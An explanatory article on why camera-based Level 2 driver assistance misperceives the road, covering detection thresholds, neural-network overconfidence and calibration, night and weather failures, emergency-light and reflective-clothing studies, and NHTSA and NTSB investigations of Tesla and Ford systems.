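# Perception failures in camera-based driver assistance and the role of driver monitoring

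## What does camera-based driver assistance do, and what is left to the driver?

Driver assistance systems do part of the driving while a person stays responsible for the rest. Simple ones hold a speed or sound a warning. More capable ones steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches, and some let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are two of these more capable systems. Both depend on cameras and on neural networks, programs that learn to interpret images from many examples. Neither makes the car self-driving. According to *About Self-Driving*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, none of the features it covers makes the car fully autonomous or replaces the driver.

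Engineers call such a system partial automation, or SAE Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Safety therefore depends on how often the software misperceives the road and how reliably a driver who is not steering notices the errors.

### From camera image to brakes

A car might be travelling at 70 mph in the middle lane of a highway at night, with driver assistance switched on and a dark shape somewhere ahead in its lane.

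A camera behind the windscreen captures a new image many times a second. The images go to perception, the part of the software that turns sensor data into objects, lanes, distances and speeds. On a Tesla, the perception network works on video, and several cameras have overlapping fields of view, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, a recall page for owners. Perception in effect produces a list of what is around the car, such as a lane line on each side, a van in the next lane 40 metres ahead moving at 68 mph, and perhaps something in the car's own lane. An image contains no direct measurement of distance, so the network has to infer it from size, position and movement between frames.

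The list goes to the planner, the part of the software that chooses the path and speed. If the list includes a stopped vehicle in the lane, the planner picks a lower speed or another path, but even a good planner will hold 70 mph if the vehicle is missing from the list. Control software then converts the choice into a steering angle and a level of power or braking, and the cycle starts again with the next image. Some newer systems learn planning together with perception, which makes the two steps harder to separate.

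### The part that stays with the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ by who does which part of the driving. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the same scale in ISO 21448 (2022), its standard on the safety of systems that depend on sensing.

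| Level | Steering and speed | Object and event detection and response | Fallback when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System |
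| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System |

At Level 2, the driver is responsible for object and event detection and response, which means monitoring the surroundings and responding properly to whatever appears. In the example, the driver has to notice the dark shape, recognise it as a car and brake or steer in time.

The level describes who is responsible and gives a buyer little information about the car's ability. Level 2 cars do detect other vehicles and slow down for them, but a car that brakes correctly for 99 out of 100 stopped vehicles is still Level 2 if a human has to brake for the hundredth.

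### Several functions, several thresholds

A driver who switches on partial automation is using several functions at once, and they do not all respond to the same evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes one such car in detail in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It examined two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise at night struck a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. The two crashes killed three people.

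Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed that the driver sets and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. When both run at the same time, they make a Level 2 system. The *Autopilot Features* part of Tesla's manual states that cruise control is active whenever Autosteer, the steering function, is active.

Hands-free driving is a mode of the same system and does not change its automation level. On the Mach-E, this mode works only on certain mapped highways at up to 80 mph, and a camera tracks the driver's gaze. The hands-required mode works on any type of road at up to 113 mph, but the car also checks for the driver's hands by measuring the force they apply to the wheel.

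Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when it calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver has not done enough to avoid it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) does not count AEB as driving automation, because it intervenes only momentarily and leaves the driver's role unchanged. AEB usually comes with forward collision warning, which only alerts the driver with lights and chimes.

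These functions can respond differently to the same object. Above 65 mph, Ford's ACC does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, which Ford chose to limit false alarms. AEB covers stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, but only when radar and camera together give high confidence. The collision warning requires less confidence, and radar alone can trigger it for moving objects. NTSB also found that a driver could turn AEB off for the rest of a trip and still use BlueCruise. On a Tesla, pressing the accelerator while Autosteer is on stops the car from braking for obstacles it has detected. Whether the car would have braked for the dark shape therefore depends on the function, the speed and whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

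### What cameras and radar measure

A camera provides fine detail and colour, which makes it the sensor for reading signs, following lane markings and telling a lorry from a bridge, but it needs light and a clear view. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, angle and speed of whatever reflects them, in darkness or daylight. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate cameras poor in rain and fog and medium at night, and radar high in all three. However, radar has low spatial resolution and difficulty distinguishing shapes, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of vehicle sensors.

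This matters a good deal for stopped vehicles because radar works best on moving objects. Overpasses and bridge abutments also return strong echoes, and the NTSB notes that manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object that only radar has detected.

Ford combines cameras and radar, a technique called fusion. The Mach-E has a forward camera, a forward mid-range radar and four short-range radars at the corners. Tesla has relied on cameras alone since it began dropping radar in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

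Wei and colleagues distinguish three types of fusion by what the software merges: raw data, features that networks extract from each sensor's data, or finished predictions. When the software merges predictions, each sensor *i* yields its own result *z*ᵢ, and a function *G* combines these into the output *Z* = *G*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ). *G* determines how the system handles an object that appears in the radar's result but not the camera's.

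Radar does not necessarily help a car detect vehicles that its camera misses. CenterFusion, a widely cited research design, uses radar to correct the distance and speed of objects that the camera has already found. On a public driving dataset, this sharply reduced the error in speed but barely improved detection, because, as *CLOCs-R* (2026) explains, radar used this way can only refine the camera's detections. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) proposes the reverse order for AEB, in which radar picks the location and the camera only has to establish whether an obstacle is there, not recognise what it is. A camera-only car avoids radar's false echoes, but it has no second kind of measurement to check for objects that the camera misses.

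### One dark shape, four outcomes

Perception networks attach a confidence score to each output, typically a number between 0 and 1. This score may differ from the probability that the output is right, and the agreement between the two is called calibration. Software then adds an object to the list only if its score *s* is at least the detection threshold *t*.

Suppose the network gives the dark shape a score of 0.4 for "vehicle" (the numbers here are invented). With a threshold of 0.5, the software discards it. That is correct if the shape is a patch of fresh asphalt, but if it is a stalled car without lights, the software has missed a real object, which is called a false negative. With a threshold of 0.3, the software keeps the shape in either case. The assisted car then slows for the stalled car, but the software also reports the asphalt as a vehicle. This is a false positive, a detection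 of something that is not there. If the car brakes for it, drivers call this phantom braking, which is itself risky when another vehicle follows closely.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only a better network or a better sensor reduces both. Waiting for a clearer view leaves less distance to brake, since at 70 mph the car covers about 31 metres every second. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* warns owners of both errors. The car's cruise control may fail to brake for a stationary vehicle when the car in front moves out of the way, especially above 50 mph, and it may slow down for vehicles that do not exist.

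The functions on one car can also apply different thresholds to the same shape. If a warning requires a confidence score of 0.3 and emergency braking requires 0.8, a score of 0.4 produces a chime but no braking. Something similar happened in a crash in Philadelphia. According to NTSB, the Mach-E's camera system registered no threat. The combined radar and camera system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, from roughly 13 metres away, but its confidence was too low for emergency braking. The collision warning, which had a lower threshold, triggered within the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to act on it.

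The worst errors for the driver are silent failures, which the system does not detect and so gives no warning about. A camera covered in mud can set off an alert, and the driver then knows to take over. When the system misses a car, there is no alert, and the speed and display stay as they would on an empty road. The FSD crashes that NHTSA reviewed involved this kind of failure. The system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and any alert about poor visibility came immediately before the crash or not at all.

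### Unsafe with no part broken

All of these cases can occur while the camera, the wiring and the computer work as their makers intended. Traditional vehicle safety engineering, which the ISO 26262 series of standards covers, deals with faults and assumes that the function is safe as long as nothing malfunctions. ISO wrote ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

The standard defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in what the designers specified or a limit on what the system can technically do. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance in a driving scene that causes this weakness to produce dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car's AEB mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and that stretch of road led to the mistake. For the dark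 shape, the triggering condition might be an unlit car on an unlit road. The same insufficiency can be present in every car of a model for years without causing harm until a triggering condition occurs.

ISO also works through an example of a Level 2 highway system with a driver-facing camera. Harm occurs in that example only if a triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path while the driver is not paying attention, and a separate triggering condition prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. ISO calls the driver's inattention "indirect misuse" and treats it as something designers should foresee.

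A driver monitoring system (DMS) is meant to prevent that coincidence. It uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attending to the road, and responds when the driver appears not to be. On the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column follows the driver's gaze. If the driver keeps looking away, the car issues increasingly urgent alerts and eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops. Such a system doesn't correct perception errors. At best it keeps the driver in a position to correct them, and the driver still needs time to respond. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on human limits in supervising automation, puts the delay between a visible hazard and the start of a response at a fraction of a second in the best case, and at tens of seconds when the driver has to think.

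### Who investigates

A hazard can count as a defect in US law even if no part is broken. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that the test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. NHTSA writes and enforces vehicle safety standards and investigates possible defects. It screens complaints, manufacturers' data and crash reports, and if these suggest a problem, it opens a preliminary evaluation, normally with a letter demanding information from the manufacturer. If questions remain, it moves to an engineering analysis, which often includes testing and inquiries to other carmakers. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 for an engineering analysis. If the evidence is sufficient and the manufacturer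 has not acted, the agency can send a letter requesting a recall, and it has the power to order one, but manufacturers usually agree to a recall earlier.

NHTSA's investigation of FSD took 17 months to move from a preliminary evaluation, opened in October 2024, to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The agency opened the investigation after crash reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order of 2021. By the time of the upgrade, the number of cars concerned had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, a Reuters story, calls the engineering analysis a required step before the agency can seek a recall. But according to NHTSA's own description, it can request a recall based on either stage.

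The NTSB investigates individual crashes in depth, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate anyone or order a recall. In its report on the two Ford crashes, it recommends that Ford keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is running and that NHTSA require driver monitoring that can limit inattention and misuse, but neither has to comply. The NTSB has classified an earlier recommendation, that NHTSA require alcohol detection in all new vehicles, as "Open—Unacceptable Response" since November 2023, and in March 2026 it could only repeat it.

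## How can a perception network be wrong and confident?

The dark shape on the highway received a score of 0.4, which leaves room for doubt. But perception networks also give scores close to 1 to objects they have misclassified, so a high score alone does not distinguish an error from a correct classification. Part of the cause is the simple arithmetic that turns a network's output into a score.

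### How an unknown object scores 99%

A classification network produces one number, called a logit, for each class it can report. A higher logit means a closer match with what the network learned about that class, but logits have no fixed scale. A function called softmax converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the score of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

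Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give this formula and take the largest score as the network's confidence.

Suppose a network has only three classes, "traffic light", "stop sign" and "speed limit sign", and an object in the image produces the logits 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 407.1. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. If the object is the moon, none of the three classes is correct, but these logits still give "traffic light" a score of 99.1%.

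Softmax compares the listed classes only with each other. A score of 99% means that "traffic light" fits much better than the other two classes, but not necessarily that it fits well. Logits of −4, −9 and −10 still yield 99.1%, because the score depends only on the differences between them.

Many detectors instead use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the logit. It scores each class separately, so all the scores can be low. A logit of −4, for example, gives only 2%. But whether an unfamiliar object produces low logits depends on training, and a logit of 6 still gives 99.8%.

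### Objects that are not on the list

Engineers fix a detector's list of classes before training starts. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses four: car, bus, truck and person. The nuScenes dataset, a common benchmark for driving research, has ten, including traffic cones and barriers. Neither list has a class for a mattress on the road. Detectors also need a way to mark regions with nothing of interest, often a "background" class. A detector can therefore mislabel an unlisted object as a listed one, or it can treat the object as background and send the planner nothing. The radar-first design in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* avoids this problem because its camera does not have to name the obstacle.

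Tesla owners have filmed several errors of the first kind. Levin's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* describes a clip, posted by an owner in July 2021, in which the car's display repeatedly showed a low, yellow moon as a yellow traffic light. The owner wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down", in a post reproduced in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* points out that the speed on the screen does not appear to change, so the clip is better evidence of the misclassification than of the braking. But a false detection can cause braking. According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, the feature slows the car for every traffic light it detects, even one that is green or off, and the driver has to confirm before the car continues.

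A longer class list would not necessarily solve two other, less obvious problems. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* describes a Model 3 that showed a stream of traffic lights on its display while travelling at more than 80 mph. The car was following a truck that carried switched-off traffic lights, so the label was correct, but the software placed them on the road as working signals. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes another Model 3 that kept braking hard on the same stretch of road, where a billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses had a picture of a stop sign on it. The owner, Andy Weedman, filmed the car stopping there. Besides recognising the object, the software would have to work out why it is there, which a human driver can tell from the truck or the frame of the billboard.

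All of these are owners' videos, as are the clips of a Burger King sign that Levin describes and of red lettering on a petrol station flag in Schrader's *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*. They show that the errors happened on the software of 2020 and 2021, but not how often, because owners don't post the many signs that their cars read correctly. They also don't show the confidence scores.

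### Judging distance from one image

The moon is an easy object to rule out for anyone who knows how far away it is. A single image does not contain that information. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance Z has a height in the image of

h = f × H / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. The camera measures only h. To obtain Z, the network has to supply H, which it infers largely from what it takes the object to be, so an error in the class can become an error in the distance. A traffic light lens 30 cm across looks as large as the moon at about 33 metres.

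A network can also identify an object correctly but misjudge its distance, especially when the object is far away. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall is 30 pixels high in the image at 50 metres and 15 pixels high at 100 metres. A one-pixel error in that height shifts the estimated distance by less than 2 metres at 50 metres and by about 7 metres at 100 metres. The distance error grows roughly with the square of the distance, and at highway speeds the car must react to distant objects.

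*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector trained on images from six cameras with one trained on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The comparison is fairly clean because most of the rest of the design was the same. On nuScenes, which counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the real object's, the camera version had a mean average precision (mAP) of 38% and the lidar version 55%. This score runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

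### When does 90% mean 90%?

A network is perfectly calibrated if, among all the outputs with a confidence of p, a share p is correct. Guo and colleagues write this as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. They use a self-driving car to explain why this matters: if the camera network is unsure about an obstacle, the car should rely more on its other sensors. A car can only do that if low confidence reliably accompanies likely errors.

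The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections.

| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
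|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 100 | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 2 points |

The ECE of 3% looks excellent, even though one in four of the most confident detections is wrong. The example is realistic. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) identifies the many detections with confidence near zero as a drawback of ECE for object detectors. It also notes that a missed object has no confidence score, so misses do not enter the calculation. In principle, a detector could miss half the cars on the road and still have an ECE of zero.

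### Why training produces high scores

Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers from 2017 were much worse calibrated than older, smaller ones. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy.

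Guo and colleagues' explanation for this overconfidence concerns the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a single example, the loss is −log p, where p is the score of the correct class. At a score of 0.9 the loss is 0.105, at 0.99 it is 0.010 and at 0.999 it is 0.001. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores towards 1. It then keeps giving high scores on new images, where it makes more mistakes. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration got worse with greater depth and width and with less weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small, though they did not claim to have established causes. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), other studies corroborated some of these findings.

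They recommended temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number T before applying softmax. Engineers choose T using images kept out of training. With T = 2, the logits 6, 1 and 0 become 3, 0.5 and 0, and the top score falls from 99% to 88%. Tuning T alone reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the moon would still be labeled a traffic light, with a score of 88%.

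That result applies to new images that resemble the training images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines inputs that do not. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there on, the differences between logits grow linearly with α. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, 5 gives 99.3% and 10 gives 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a very mild condition, the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature T only delays this,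 because the differences still grow with α.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not transfer directly to cameras, because pixel values have a maximum and no image can be infinitely far from the training data. Even so, it means designers cannot assume that confidence will fall by itself as scenes become stranger, and have to build that behaviour in. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give the same score to every class on images of noise, which also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a class of a particular form rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

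### Rare objects and unfamiliar scenes

On real roads, unfamiliar scenes are usually more ordinary. A network may meet scenes that differ from those it learned from because it is night or the car is in another country, which engineers call distribution shift. Mahin and colleagues isolated the effect by training five detectors only on clear daytime images and testing them, without adjustment, on another dataset. Depending on the detector, mAP fell by 50 to 63% at night and by 19 to 35% in rain.

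For YOLO11m, the detector with the highest score in clear daylight, the results for individual classes suggest that rarity also matters.

| Class | Examples in training | Average precision by day | Fall at night | Objects in the night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 83% | 22% | 2,000 |
| Person | 16,784 | 64% | 35% | 829 |
| Truck | 7,424 | 63% | 91% | 22 |
| Bus | 2,732 | 62% | 78% | 57 |

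Buses are larger than cars and should be easier to see, but the training set contained 51 cars for every bus. Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences to size, structure and lighting. The number of training examples fits the pattern at least as well, although 22 trucks are too few to give a precise figure for trucks. Carmakers do train on night images, so the drops are weak evidence about any car on sale, but they indicate what can happen in conditions missing from a carmaker's data.

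Calibration varied between detectors. DETR, a transformer-based detector, had an ECE of 44% by day and 58% at night. YOLOv8n, a small and fast detector, had an ECE of 1.6% by day and 1.4% at night, even though its mAP fell by 58%. Mahin and colleagues took these low values to mean that its confidence was reliable. But ECE leaves out missed objects, so the detector could lose more than half of its performance without its ECE rising. Similarly, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that distribution shift harms detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and that recalibration can repair the confidence scores while accuracy still falls.

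### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Tests on complete cars show that a small change in appearance can be enough to cause a failure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, ran one such test on automatic emergency braking (AEB) for pedestrians. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark. All three cars used cameras, and two also had radar.

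The mannequin crossed from the near or far side of the road. It wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips move with the body, which helps human drivers recognise a person. The road had either no street lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. This gave 24 combinations with low beams, and Kidd and Spivey added two with high beams and black clothes. They ran up to three trials of each combination.

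The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. The table shows how much speed the cars lost before impact when their low beams were on. A value of 100% means the car avoided the mannequin.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None without street lighting, some at 10 and 20 lux | 30% without lighting, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | 100% |
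| White | Some at 10 and 20 lux | 34% on average | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | None | 53% to 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all trials but one |

The Honda and the Mazda performed worse with the strips, though both had slowed for the same mannequin in plain black when there was enough light. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke the outline of a person into separate pieces. They also suggest that standard test mannequins encourage makers to design narrowly for the test. Both explanations fit a network trained on few images of pedestrians with bright bands on dark limbs. However, Kidd and Spivey report collisions and speed reductions, which cannot show whether the software failed to detect a person or detected one with too little confidence to brake.

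IIHS also tested only three cars, and it did not test strips on fluorescent fabric, which road workers wear. The Subaru's results show that the task was feasible with 2023 technology. Pedestrian AEB reduces crashes by 27% overall, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), but Kidd and Spivey note that earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Performance has since improved. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, the systems avoided the pedestrian at night in 60% of cases in 2025, up from zero in 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's news item *AAA*. The effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

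### Flashing emergency lights

After a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot struck parked emergency vehicles, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, studied how the emergency lights might contribute to such crashes (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025, *PaniCar*). They ran publicly available detectors on their own recordings, so they could examine the confidence scores directly.

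Researchers fitted a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four object detectors on every frame. With the lights off, confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and in three of the detectors it dropped below 0.4. The confidence of one detector, SSD, was 0.98 in a frame without the lights and 0.03 in a frame with them. Confidence fluctuated similarly in recordings from six other driver assistance or dashboard cameras and a smartphone.

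To check that the flashing caused this, Feldman and colleagues measured the rhythm of a blue light with a light sensor. It pulsed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. The flare changes the car's colours in the image, which changes the scores. In a series of recordings from afternoon to night, the lowest score that the detector Faster R-CNN gave a car with flashing lights fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in the dark. The scores also varied with the type of light. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames, but with red and blue lights, 20% of the scores were below 0.4.

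This confident error has a different cause, the same one as in the case of the dark shape on the highway. The network appropriately gives the car a low score because the image is bad, but the detection threshold then discards both the car and the information that the network was uncertain.

Feldman and colleagues did not have access to Tesla's own detector, and they say that their findings may not explain the actual crashes. The four detectors they tested were trained on general photographs rather than driving data. They reported the results to NHTSA, which replied that it knew of driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment fell outside its programme for reporting security flaws. People can deliberately craft images and objects to mislead a network, but the lights on a police car can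 mislead one without anyone intending it.

They also built a fix in which a network removes the flare from each frame, a detector retrained on artificial flashing lights examines the cleaned image, and the software merges the results with those of the original detector. For the detector YOLOv3, average confidence on videos of emergency vehicles rose from 0.50 to 0.71. The share of scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so the benefit depends on the threshold. They measured quality only by confidence and did not count false alarms.

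### What the remedies can repair

Recalibration is the easiest general remedy. In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, the best standard correction, fitted separately for each class, reduced the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0% on ordinary scenes. On images with simulated faults and bad weather, it reduced the error from 13.0% to 7.4%. The reduction was about 5.6 percentage points in both settings, but the remaining error was roughly two and a half times as large on the degraded images. Recalibration also adjusts only the scores of objects the network has detected, so it could lower the score of the moon but could not recover a pedestrian in reflective strips whom the network missed.

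An ensemble runs several networks and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried six, each with a different random starting point. The calibration error was 9.1%, slightly worse than the single network's, and mAP fell from 38% to 33%. A variant that needs only one network, and switches off random parts of it over repeated runs, did no better at 9.5%. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the step that merges the six sets of boxes, which combines neighbouring objects such as traffic cones, so better merging might help. But networks that share their training images and class list are likely to share the errors that come from them. For example, six networks without a class for the moon can all label it a traffic light.

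Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs unlike the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a common version that treats an input as an outlier if the network's confidence is below a threshold. This fails when confidence is wrongly high. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead adjusted confidence based on how closely the network's internal description of each object resembled those of correctly detected training objects. For a detector trained on data from Boston and tested on data from Singapore, standard recalibration cut the calibration error from 10.1% to 5.1%, and their method cut it to 3.6%.

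Such a measure might flag the moon, though nobody appears to have tested this. It would probably not flag the lights on the truck, which look just like the traffic lights in the training data. It could also make a car with flashing emergency lights harder to detect, if the software lowers the car's score for looking unfamiliar and the threshold then discards it. Knowing that an object is unfamiliar improves safety only if the planner responds by slowing down or alerting the driver.

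Tracking, which links detections from successive frames, should work well for telling the moon from a traffic light. A traffic light 33 metres away roughly doubles in apparent size by the time the car has covered half the distance, which takes about half a second at 70 mph, while the moon stays the same size. Growth can't distinguish the picture on the billboard from a real sign, because both grow as the car approaches. Trackers also depend on the detector for their input, and none of the three that Feldman and colleagues tested on top of Faster R-CNN made up for the detections lost to the emergency lights. When the lights flash 1.3 times a second, a car at 70 mph travels about 24 metres between flashes.

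A second sensor helps because it does not depend on the same image. Flashing lights do not disturb radar, but a parked vehicle is the kind of object radar handles worst. Radar also cannot detect the colour of a signal or the picture on a billboard, so it helps little with either. In the IIHS test, two of the three cars had radar, so at least one of the two that kept hitting the mannequin had it.

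The evidence for lidar is stronger. *DepthFusion* (2025) combined lidar with cameras, and its mAP fell by 6.7 points, to 63%, across a range of simulated faults and by less than 3 points in bad weather. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six detectors that combine several sensors and found that most coped with either a camera failure or an incomplete lidar signal, but performance dropped substantially when both happened together.

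## Why do assisted cars drive into stopped vehicles and barriers?

No carmaker builds a car that brakes whenever an object might be real, even though this would limit the harm from doubtful detections. The reason is that roads are lined with motionless things that pose no danger, such as signs, parked cars, bridge supports and shadows, while a vehicle stopped in the car's own lane is very rare by comparison. Software that brakes readily for that vehicle will also brake for some of the harmless objects.

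### How many false alarms for each real hazard?

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a car passes ten static objects a mile that software could mistake for an obstacle, and comes up behind a real stopped car once every 100,000 miles. Between one stopped car and the next, the software has to judge a million harmless objects. With n objects per mile, an error rate of q per object and d real hazards per mile,

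false brakes per real hazard = n × q / d

| Error rate per object | False brakes per real stopped car | Share of braking that is justified | One false brake for a driver covering 12,000 miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% | Every 8 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% | Every 10 months |

The third column assumes that the software detects every real stopped car. At the higher error rate, it classifies 99.999% of harmless objects correctly, but ten out of eleven times that it brakes, it is responding to a harmless object.

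Real software also evaluates each object many times. At 30 images a second, an object in view for five seconds gives it 150 chances to make a mistake. Engineers can require a detection to persist over several images before the car responds, but at 70 mph the car travels 16 metres in half a second. This requirement also helps less than it might, because a network that misidentifies an object in one image tends to misidentify it in the next. It may make the same mistake on the next trip, as happened with the stop sign on the billboard.

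How sure should the software be before it brakes? Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, F the harm from braking for nothing and M the harm from failing to brake for a real obstacle. Braking is the better choice if

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false brake (another invented number), the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle is 1%. But at Level 2 the driver is supposed to brake when the system does not. If drivers catch 99% of the misses, the expected harm of a miss falls to that of a false brake, and the threshold rises to 50%. If they catch only half, the threshold is 2%. So a system that brakes only when it is nearly certain makes sense only if the driver is watching the road.

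### Phantom braking investigations

NHTSA has investigated false braking in several makes. In February 2022 it opened a preliminary evaluation of the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 cars. The investigation had grown to cover 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own files, by the time NHTSA closed it in June 2026 (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026).

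A car on a highway typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The complaints concerned cruise control and the systems built on it, not automatic emergency braking, which sounds a warning when it brakes. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

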